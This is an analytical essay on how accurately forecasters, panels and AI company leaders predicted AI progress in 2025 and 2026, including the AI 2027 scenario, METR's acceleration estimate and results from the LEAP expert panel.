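Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, finished third on the leaderboard. She made her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and later scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's score exceeded her forecast almost immediately. Her forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings were close, and her forecast of public concern was somewhat too high.

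Her revenue forecast was $17 billion, which she considered her worst answer by far. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking about revenue for the whole of 2025, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realized that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the match was a coincidence.

Cotra noticed that these errors are the opposite of the ones people are usually thought to make, which are underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be. She felt she had made the usual mistakes in earlier years but had no recorded predictions to check. Many people must be in the same position, and their memories of having been too cautious or too excited about AI are not good evidence.

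Her errors soon seemed to change direction again. In January 2026 she forecast the length of software task that AI systems would be able to complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The best measured figure was just under five hours, and her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March she already thought this was clearly too low, even though it assumed roughly a fivefold increase in a year, as she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Lowering her 2026 forecast to correct for her 2025 benchmark errors would have made it worse.

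Respondents' views about the more distant future made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Higher scores are better, and the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. The first group gave higher forecasts on FrontierMath, so the groups disagreed about the year ahead as well as about 2030.

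The AI Futures Project notes that, because its respondents were about right on benchmarks, one could naively conclude that the world is on course for their median date of 2030. The same reasoning would support the people who expected a later date, because they forecast the benchmarks just as well. Someone who believes that benchmarks leave out most of what makes human workers useful can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI gives as an example his disagreement with Lifland, which another year of benchmark scores would not settle.

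## Did the people who expected the fastest progress overshoot?

In April 2025, less than three months after AI Digest's survey closed, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop through the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the five authors, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that speed up its own research. By March 2027 its AI is better at programming than any human, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at all intellectual work.

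The scenario gives numbers and dates for many of its steps, so anyone can check them. Up to the summer of 2026, progress was slower than in the scenario on most of these measures. This is the best evidence that some forecasters expected too much after 2022, but it became less convincing in November.

### The most likely path and the median

AI 2027 describes the single path its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later. A forecaster might give a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is in 2030.

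Writing a scenario one step at a time makes its timeline even shorter. A step can take years longer than expected, but it can't finish early by more than its expected length, so a scenario that gives every step its most likely length will usually end too early.

For both reasons, even a well-calibrated author should expect reality to fall behind a scenario like this one. Lifland recalls in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that his own median for an AI that programs better than any human was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario. Such an AI could therefore arrive later than in the scenario but still earlier than his median.

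### Measuring the pace of progress

The AI Futures Project grades its predictions with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In its simplest form:

Pace = time a change took in the scenario ÷ time it took in reality

OpenAI's valuation provides a rough example. Investors valued the company at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October, so its pace was about 0.33 times the scenario's (2 ÷ 6).

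The multiplier is roughly the inverse of the gain ratio, so a pace of 0.65 means the scenario included about one and a half times as much progress as occurred.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. At that pace, events that the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months and happen in late 2027, and events from the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they estimated that the events of this period would instead happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

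The 65% comes from averaging within each category of prediction and then across categories. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. For example, if all seven had a pace of 100% and the other eight, spread over four categories, had a pace of 50%, the average over predictions would be 73%, while the average over the five categories would be 60%.

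The authors preferred grading by category because they didn't think computing power deserved nearly half the weight. They were most unsure about how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power. Their choice seems right, and since it lowered their scenario's grade, they can't have made it to flatter themselves.

They later added a note estimating the pace at about 75%, based on data up to July 2026. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

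Part of this rise may come from a change in the questions. The August update left out old predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, which had been some of the worst. Dropping them makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but the February figure is the better guide to how accurate the scenario was in its first year because it includes them.

### Where the scenario was too fast and too slow

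| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Overprediction |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Overprediction |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | Slight underprediction |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion | Underprediction |

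The largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was for scores to rise 13 points from 72% within a few months. They rose 2.5 points, so the forecast gain was 5.2 times the actual gain. Scores passed 85% by April 2026, at most about ten months later than forecast.

By contrast, these forecasters, who were among the most aggressive in the field, underestimated revenue, and by a growing margin. OpenAI was slightly ahead of the scenario in late 2025. By September 2026, according to Todd, the highest-earning AI company was Anthropic, with about 1.7 times the revenue in the scenario. It had already passed the $55 billion forecast for the leading company in 2026.

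Whether AI 2027 overshot on coding time horizons depends on which curve counts as its forecast. Time horizons are METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, counted in human working time. In February 2026, the horizon at 80% reliability was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of AI 2027's April 2025 model. But the graph published with the scenario contained an error and showed a faster curve, and the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of that curve. The 1.04 figure is fairer to the model, but 0.66 is a fairer score for the published forecast because readers in 2025 saw only the faster curve.

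Even the slower curve may be too fast. It rises to about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In October, Todd thought that his own forecast of six hours was on track. If he is right, the measured horizon will end the year at a twentieth of the curve's value, though it was on pace in February. The AI Futures Project had warned that horizons would become harder to measure as AI improved, so the tests may understate what the newest models can do.

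In August the authors said their biggest error was in forecasting how much AI would be on people's minds. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although they thought AI had been on people's minds much more over the past year.

They also gave themselves a low grade for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software. They lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025 after METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. By the new estimate, uplift had only just reached the scenario's starting level at the end of 2025.

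This makes the grade harsh. Suppose the forecast was that uplift would grow from 1.3 to 1.5 in a year, and it actually grew from 1.1 to 1.3. The growth would match the forecast, but measured against the original curve there would be no progress, because uplift would end the year where the curve began. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that uplift had definitely grown during 2025, but that the absolute level was very uncertain.

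Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up better than its numbers. AI agents for everyday errands appeared but few people used them, while coding agents spread quickly. The authors expected one company to lead the others by three to nine months, but later put the real lead at two months or less. They also predicted that China's government would bring its AI projects together in mid-2026, but by August they saw no sign of it. The authors made these judgements themselves, and a less friendly grader might have been stricter about the vaguer passages.

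### What changed in November 2026

On 5 November METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

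Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now speeding up AI progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. The scenario reaches a speed-up of this size around April 2027, so reality was five months ahead. On this measure, 24 months of the scenario took 19 months in reality, or about 1.26 times the scenario's pace.

The forecasters had not expected this either. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who studies how AI affects AI research, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If METR is right, the forecasters' August predictions were too slow, although their scenario had looked too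 fast in February.

It seems unlikely that a single, steady measure of progress would have changed so much. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI progress would have covered about six and a half months of the story by February 2026. To be five months ahead in November, it would have had to cover another 17 and a half months of the story in nine months. Some of the change is probably real acceleration. But the February figure averaged many measures, while the November figure follows only one of them, which METR had just measured with information that outsiders didn't have. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

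METR's estimate is uncertain. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

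Whether the scenario was too slow or too fast could depend on which estimate of the acceleration is right, METR's main estimate of 1.9 or the estimate of 1.4 for all developers. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it sped up overall progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, under the first estimate and about 1.3 under the second. Overall progress also depends on how fast computing power grows, so software progress alone must have sped up by more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that doubling overall progress through software would take software progress about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Scaled down in proportion, an overall speed-up of 1.7 needs software progress 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, and one of 1.3 needs it 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. In the scenario, the software speed-up reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026, so reality is ahead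 of the scenario under METR's main estimate and behind it under the estimate for all developers.

The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that he at first largely agreed with METR, but now thinks Anthropic may have sped up partly because its researchers had more computing power for experiments. That would make AI's share smaller than 80%. He also points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Its results don't test the scenario's biggest claim, that such automation leads quickly to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything.

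*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the scenario is far too fast. Naam compares its time horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google for the tasks that AI completes in real work. At 80% reliability, the scenario's horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

Most of this gap comes from the difference between performance on benchmarks and performance on real work. Naam's estimates of the same models' time horizons on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times the companies' figures, so the scenario's horizons are only about three times as long as those estimates. If horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026, that makes the scenario about six months too fast on time horizons. On METR's main estimate, it is five months too slow on AI-driven speed-up. The larger gap still matters because the authors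 had used time horizons to predict when AI would replace programmers.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts show why it would have been premature to treat the February grade as final. During 2025, he and Lifland moved their forecasts later. At the start of 2026, his median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. It was mid-2028 by April, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August it was November 2027. In November, the new update reported that all its authors expected AI to outperform human AI researchers at some point in 2027. Nobody knows yet which of these dates is closest. But before the scenario's final year began, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast earlier by more than he had moved it later in 2025.

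### Dated predictions by company leaders

Todd thinks the people who were too optimistic about the past 18 months were mostly company leaders, and that they were off by "only a little". He suggests as a rule of thumb that what a leader says will happen in six months will take six to 18 months.

The best-known example is a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. On 10 March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in 12 months it might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant, so the forecast would fail the Clairvoyance Test, which requires a forecast to be specific enough that someone who could see the future could say whether it came true.

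If Amodei meant code in general, he was badly wrong. In October 2025, a month after his deadline, Google reported that AI was generating nearly half of its code. Few companies use AI more than Google, and even there his figure was about 40 points too high. The Hypermind forecasters' error on MATH in 2022 was slightly smaller, and their figure was too low.

If Amodei meant code at Anthropic, he was much closer. In October 2025 he said the 90% figure was now true there. But in January 2026 a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, which suggests he had been describing some teams rather than the whole company. On this reading the forecast was probably a few months late, well within Todd's rule. The stronger forecast of "essentially all" by March 2026 was less likely to be met on time.

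The forecasts of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had mixed results. In January 2025 he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Coding agents did sell quickly, and Anthropic's was earning more than $500 million a year by September. But Todd reports that workers used AI for only 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025, so any effect on most companies' output was probably small. In June 2025 Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that could produce novel insights. Most AI researchers would have thought this too optimistic, but the mathematical results of that autumn made it one of the better forecasts of the period.

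In April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. That did not happen, and he has since changed the date to the end of 2026. He postponed the date by a year each time it came near, so his predictions contained little information about when AI would reach that level.

Todd's judgement fits Amodei on the narrow reading and some of Altman's statements, but not Musk, or Amodei on the broad reading. It also depends on measuring errors in months rather than in proportion to the forecast. If an event expected in six months takes 18, the forecast is only a year off, but progress has run at 33% of the predicted pace, about half of the 65% that *AI 2027* scored in February. The same proportional error would be serious over longer horizons, since an event predicted in five years would arrive ten years late.

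There is also no fixed list of leaders' predictions to score. People remember the most striking ones, and leaders can choose which to repeat. Leaders also have reasons to sound confident, since they are raising money and hiring. A fair test would collect every dated prediction before its deadline passes and score them all.

The boldest predictions have not yet been settled. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that human-level AI was plausible by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's predictions as three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. In the wrong one, he underestimated freely available models, which he expected to fade.

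Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning systems better than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but argues that it is unlikely to come true. It also faults Anthropic for not making intermediate predictions that people could check before the deadline.

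## Did expert panels still underestimate AI in 2025 and 2026?

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting the kind of intermediate predictions that Redwood Research wanted from Anthropic. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute asks the same people five or six questions roughly every month. The panel is due to run for at least three years.

Few LEAP questions have reached their deadlines. The panel underestimated AI on the ones that have, and on several others where AI has already passed the forecast. Some of these errors came partly from an outdated starting figure. The panel has been right about employment so far.

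### Who answers, and how the answers become one forecast

Murphy and colleagues counted 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. LEAP includes more kinds of experts than AI Impacts' survey but far fewer machine-learning researchers.

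Experts receive about $167 for each survey, superforecasters half as much, and members of the public $8. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, which it measures with proper scoring rules. AI Impacts' survey offers no such prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Each question comes with background information and, where possible, a recent figure to start from.

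On most numerical questions, panelists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. The headline forecast is the median of their 50th percentiles. Before taking this median, the institute weights the experts' answers to match the pool of people it invited. Of the experts who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. The weighting corrects most of both imbalances but made little difference to the results.

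To measure disagreement, Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three percentiles and combine the curves into one distribution. Its variance splits into two parts:

Total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Each forecaster's own uncertainty made up 49% of the overall uncertainty in the experts' answers, and disagreement between forecasters made up 51%. A median forecast can therefore leave out a wide spread of views. On the math benchmark FrontierMath, the median forecast for 2030 was 75%, but a quarter of experts expected 60% or less and another quarter expected 90% or more.

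### Forecasts and results so far

| Question | Asked | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% (final) |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | 55% | similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
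| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | Nov.–Dec. 2025 | 14% | – | – | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Autumn 2025 | about 4% | about 4% | about 4% | 5.7% (final) |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | – | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

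The forecasts for work and revenue are Todd's figures. He writes that "most" forecasters expected 4% for work, without separating the groups.

Questions due on 31 December 2026 or later have no final score yet. But several are about the highest result that any AI system achieves by the deadline, which can't go down over time. Once the record passes a forecast, we know the forecast was too low, and the gap can't shrink.

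Overestimates take longer to confirm than underestimates. If AI is going to fall short of a forecast for the end of 2026, nobody can be sure until then. A list of record-score questions that are decided early will therefore show only underestimates, even if the panel's forecasts are accurate overall. Only the two rows for the end of 2025 avoid this problem, and in both the panel's forecast was too low.

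### Mathematics and programming

The experts' forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 9.7 points too low, and the public's was 13.7 points too low. The best score when the institute wrote the question was 19%. The experts expected it to rise by 12 points, and it rose by 21.7, which gives them a gain ratio (expected gain divided by actual gain) of 0.55. The public's ratio was 0.37.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a final score of 40.7%, slightly below the median expert's 75th percentile of 41.3% but above the public's, which was 35%. On this question alone, the experts look somewhat too cautious but not badly calibrated.

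AI Digest's respondents had answered the same question at least five months earlier, and their median was 40%. LEAP's experts had better credentials, a shorter forecasting period and a financial incentive to be accurate, but their error was larger. One reason may be that many of AI Digest's respondents started from o3's estimated 24%, while LEAP's panelists saw Epoch AI's lower figure of 19%. Luck also partly explains the accuracy of AI Digest's median.

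In their written explanations, some panelists with high forecasts pointed to older benchmarks. One noted that AI had mastered GPQA, a set of difficult science questions released in late 2023, in less than two years. The same panelist thought existing models might already pass 30% if given enough computing power to work on each problem. Those with low forecasts thought that the fastest progress was over, or that good training data for advanced mathematics was too scarce. One mathematician doubted that language models could ever supply the conceptual creativity that hard mathematics needs.

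The experts' forecasts were fairly close at a horizon of about five months but far too low for every later date. Todd reports a score of 94% by September 2026, 39 points above what the experts expected at the end of 2027 and 19 points above what they expected at the end of 2030. It is also slightly above the median expert's 75th percentile for 2030, which was 93%.

Part of the jump could come from changes to the test, because the 94% is probably a score on the corrected version that Epoch AI released in June 2026. In the extreme case, if no model could get credit before the correction for the 42% of problems that had errors, and the best model now solves them all, its score on the old version would be about 52%. That is three points below the experts' forecast for the end of 2027, with fifteen months to go. Their 2027 forecast would still look too low, though it would be too early to judge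 their 2030 forecast. The true effect of the correction must be smaller, because models could sometimes get credit for problems with errors.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so AI reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. By either figure, AI had passed the 2026 forecast before the year began.

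The size of this miss is less certain than its direction. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the hard section had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points. When panelists made their forecasts, the leading models had each solved one problem and together had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck could explain a score of 33%. If the 53% score also came from 15 problems, luck is not a plausible explanation for it, because such a model would solve eight or more less than once in 2,000 attempts.

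Luck also raises the record score, because many models take the test, the problems change from quarter to quarter, and only the best score counts. A forecaster who correctly judged the ability of a typical leading model would still tend to forecast too low a record.

The panel was also too cautious about famous open math problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. About a year later, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one.

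### How long a task can AI complete?

The newest scored forecasts are for METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

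Todd says that most forecasters expected three hours and that AI reached this in April. This slightly understates the forecasts of the experts and superforecasters, whose medians were higher. The May result exceeded only the public's forecast, by six minutes. But AI had covered more than 80% of the year's expected gain within three weeks of the survey's opening. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track. If he is right, all three groups' medians will be far too low.

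The panel's forecast started too low, but its growth rate was reasonable. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar long-run trend, with horizons at 50% reliability doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Starting from 3.1 hours in May, the same growth rate leads to about 6.6 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast.

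For later years, the panel expected growth to slow sharply. If horizons kept doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours, they would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030, the superforecasters' was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Experts made the same assumption about FrontierMath, where it has already proved wrong. Growth in horizons could still slow, for instance because computing power may become harder to add.

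These measurements are rough because, as Cotra explains, METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they take a person. For one model released in early 2026, the estimate at 50% reliability was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 18-minute gap between the May result and the experts' forecast therefore means very little, but a gap of several hours at the end of the year would mean more.

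### Work and revenue

The forecast for AI-assisted work was too low, but panelists may have expected slightly too much growth. LEAP asked panelists to forecast the share of US working hours that people spend with help from generative AI. The institute showed them a starting figure of 2%, from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft put the share for November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%.

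If the typical forecast was 4%, as Todd reports, panelists expected a rise of two percentage points from the figure they had seen. The actual rise was 1.6 points, from the corrected midpoint of 4.1% to the result of 5.7%. Panelists therefore slightly overpredicted the rise, with a gain ratio of 1.25, even though their forecast was 1.7 points too low. The range in the later draft is so wide that neither difference shows much about the panel's judgment.

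Revenue forecasts are harder to score because revenue depends on accounting. When a customer pays for an AI model through a cloud company, the developer can count the whole payment as revenue or only its own share. Axios reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The $20 billion difference between the two methods is twice the amount by which the companies' combined revenue had passed the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion in July.

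The forecast was probably still too low. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $65 billion in September, and OpenAI's would be about $50 billion on the lower count, for a total of about $115 billion with three months of the year left. But the total still includes Anthropic's sales through partners in full, and revenue could fall before the deadline.

### An error about what models could already do

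In a study separate from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030 (*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, July 2025). Tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already reached this level by April 2025.

The forecasters underestimated AI by at least five years. They were wrong about what models could do at about the time they were answering, rather than about how fast AI would improve, and correcting that error required running the test, not studying trends more carefully. Good answers on a written test also don't show that a model can guide an untrained person through laboratory work, so the result is better evidence of what the forecasters knew about AI than of how close a disaster is.

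### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared his own and several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

LEAP's figures support what he says about the public. The public's medians were the lowest on FrontierMath and on time horizons, and across the questions in the first three surveys the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons. The figures give less support to his view of superforecasters. Superforecasters and experts made similar forecasts on FrontierMath, and on time horizons the superforecasters' medians were slightly higher and therefore closer to the actual results. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in the 2022 tournament, but the gap has since become small. Murphy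 and colleagues found that experts still tended to expect more progress where the two groups disagreed in 2025.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and says he rushed his forecasts. By his count, the outcome fell within his interval for three of the five forecasts he discusses, and the other two forecasts were much too low.

| Question | Todd's forecast | His assessment |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | Much too low |
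| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | Much too low |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track |
| Work assisted by AI, 2027 | 12% | Could be on track |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Possibly too high |

Todd dates his 32% forecast for FrontierMath to the end of 2026. That date is probably a mistake, because the institute asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Todd also says he was more bullish than most, but 32% for 2026 would have been low compared with the experts' 31% for 2025 and 55% for 2027. If his forecast was for the end of 2025, it was about nine points too low rather than more than 60. His forecast for 2030 was 97%, well above the experts' median and only three points above the score AI had reached by September 2026.

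His revenue forecast is the only one of the five that may turn out too high. He was less cautious than the panel on most of these questions, but his errors were mostly in the same direction. He also checked some of his less formal predictions from March 2025 about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He judged about three on track and three or four too slow.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own, and most of the deadlines haven't passed yet. His comparison is useful because other people can check its numbers, but five questions from one forecaster aren't enough to show how accurate well-informed people were in general.

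Panelists have become somewhat less cautious. The institute asked in its first survey, and again in spring 2026, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts in nine months. Nobody will know before 2040 whether this made their forecasts more accurate.

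### A share that looked like a probability

The institute also misreported one of LEAP's most quoted results. The first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and no human software engineer can outperform it. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. That is a forecast of a vote, and it can differ a good deal from a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people will disagree about what they are seeing. The share she expects is:

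0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

Her answer would look like a probability of about one in five, which is more than twice what she believes.

After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of *Introducing LEAP*. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. The report is now accurate, but the answers are still ambiguous. Some panelists probably gave the probability of each scenario, while others gave the share of panelists they expected to choose it, and nobody can tell which panelists gave which.

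Another difficulty is that even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expected less than this still had to treat "slow" as the best match. The institute had used the 23% to show that experts expected much less progress than company leaders, but these difficulties make it weak evidence for that. They don't affect the results in the first table, which come from questions about plain quantities.

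### Jobs

Panelists' expectations about employment have held up better. In the first survey, experts, superforecasters and the public generally expected no significant losses of blue-collar or service jobs by 2027 or 2030. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by recent trends. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI had not yet had large effects on employment or the size of the economy, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

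The panel's jobs forecast was a real success, because the panel had heard confident predictions of the opposite. In May 2025, for example, Dario Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. But the forecast was also easy to get right, since employment usually changes slowly and a guess of "no change" would have given the same answer. A forecaster who underestimated both AI's abilities and how quickly companies would use them could have been right about jobs for the wrong reason.

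The employment questions don't resolve until the end of 2027 and 2030, and the five years in Amodei's forecast end in May 2030. The experts were also less united than their median suggests, since a quarter of them expected white-collar employment to fall by more than 4% by 2030.

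## Can the earlier and later forecasts be compared fairly?

On MATH, the experts in the 2022 tournament missed by about 15 points on one measure. AI Digest's respondents, forecasting in late 2024, missed by about 10 points on average. The later error was about a third smaller, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2022 experts were forecasting about twice as far ahead, and the two groups were different people forecasting different tests. Arithmetic can correct for only some of these differences.

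### Different horizons

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had to predict further ahead than those surveyed by AI Digest and LEAP. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to Hadshar, who analyzed the AI forecasts with the organizers. Their benchmark questions were about 2024, up to 26 months away, and AI reached Olympiad gold nearly three years after forecasting ended. AI Digest's respondents predicted about a year ahead, and the LEAP experts' only fully resolved benchmark forecast was made about five months ahead.

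Errors usually grow with the horizon, but how quickly depends on what causes them. If a forecaster has assumed the wrong steady rate of progress, doubling the horizon doubles the error. If the error comes from many independent surprises that partly cancel, doubling the horizon multiplies the typical error by about 1.4, the square root of two.

The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8%, the best score by 1 January 2025. The tournament experts' median forecast was 80%, which was 14.8 points too low by this measure. Scaled from 26 months to one year, the error is 6.8 points under the first assumption and about 10 under the second. AI Digest's respondents missed by 10.1 points, so the apparent improvement disappears.

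The experts may have done better still. Their 95th percentile was 95%, so they gave about a 5% chance to a score of 94.8% or more. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that they had given the outcome a 21.4% chance, so the tournament probably used a lower score than Metaculus did, perhaps because of an earlier cutoff or stricter rules. If the experts' distribution was roughly bell-shaped, 21.4% corresponds to a score of about 87%, and their forecast was only 7 points too low.

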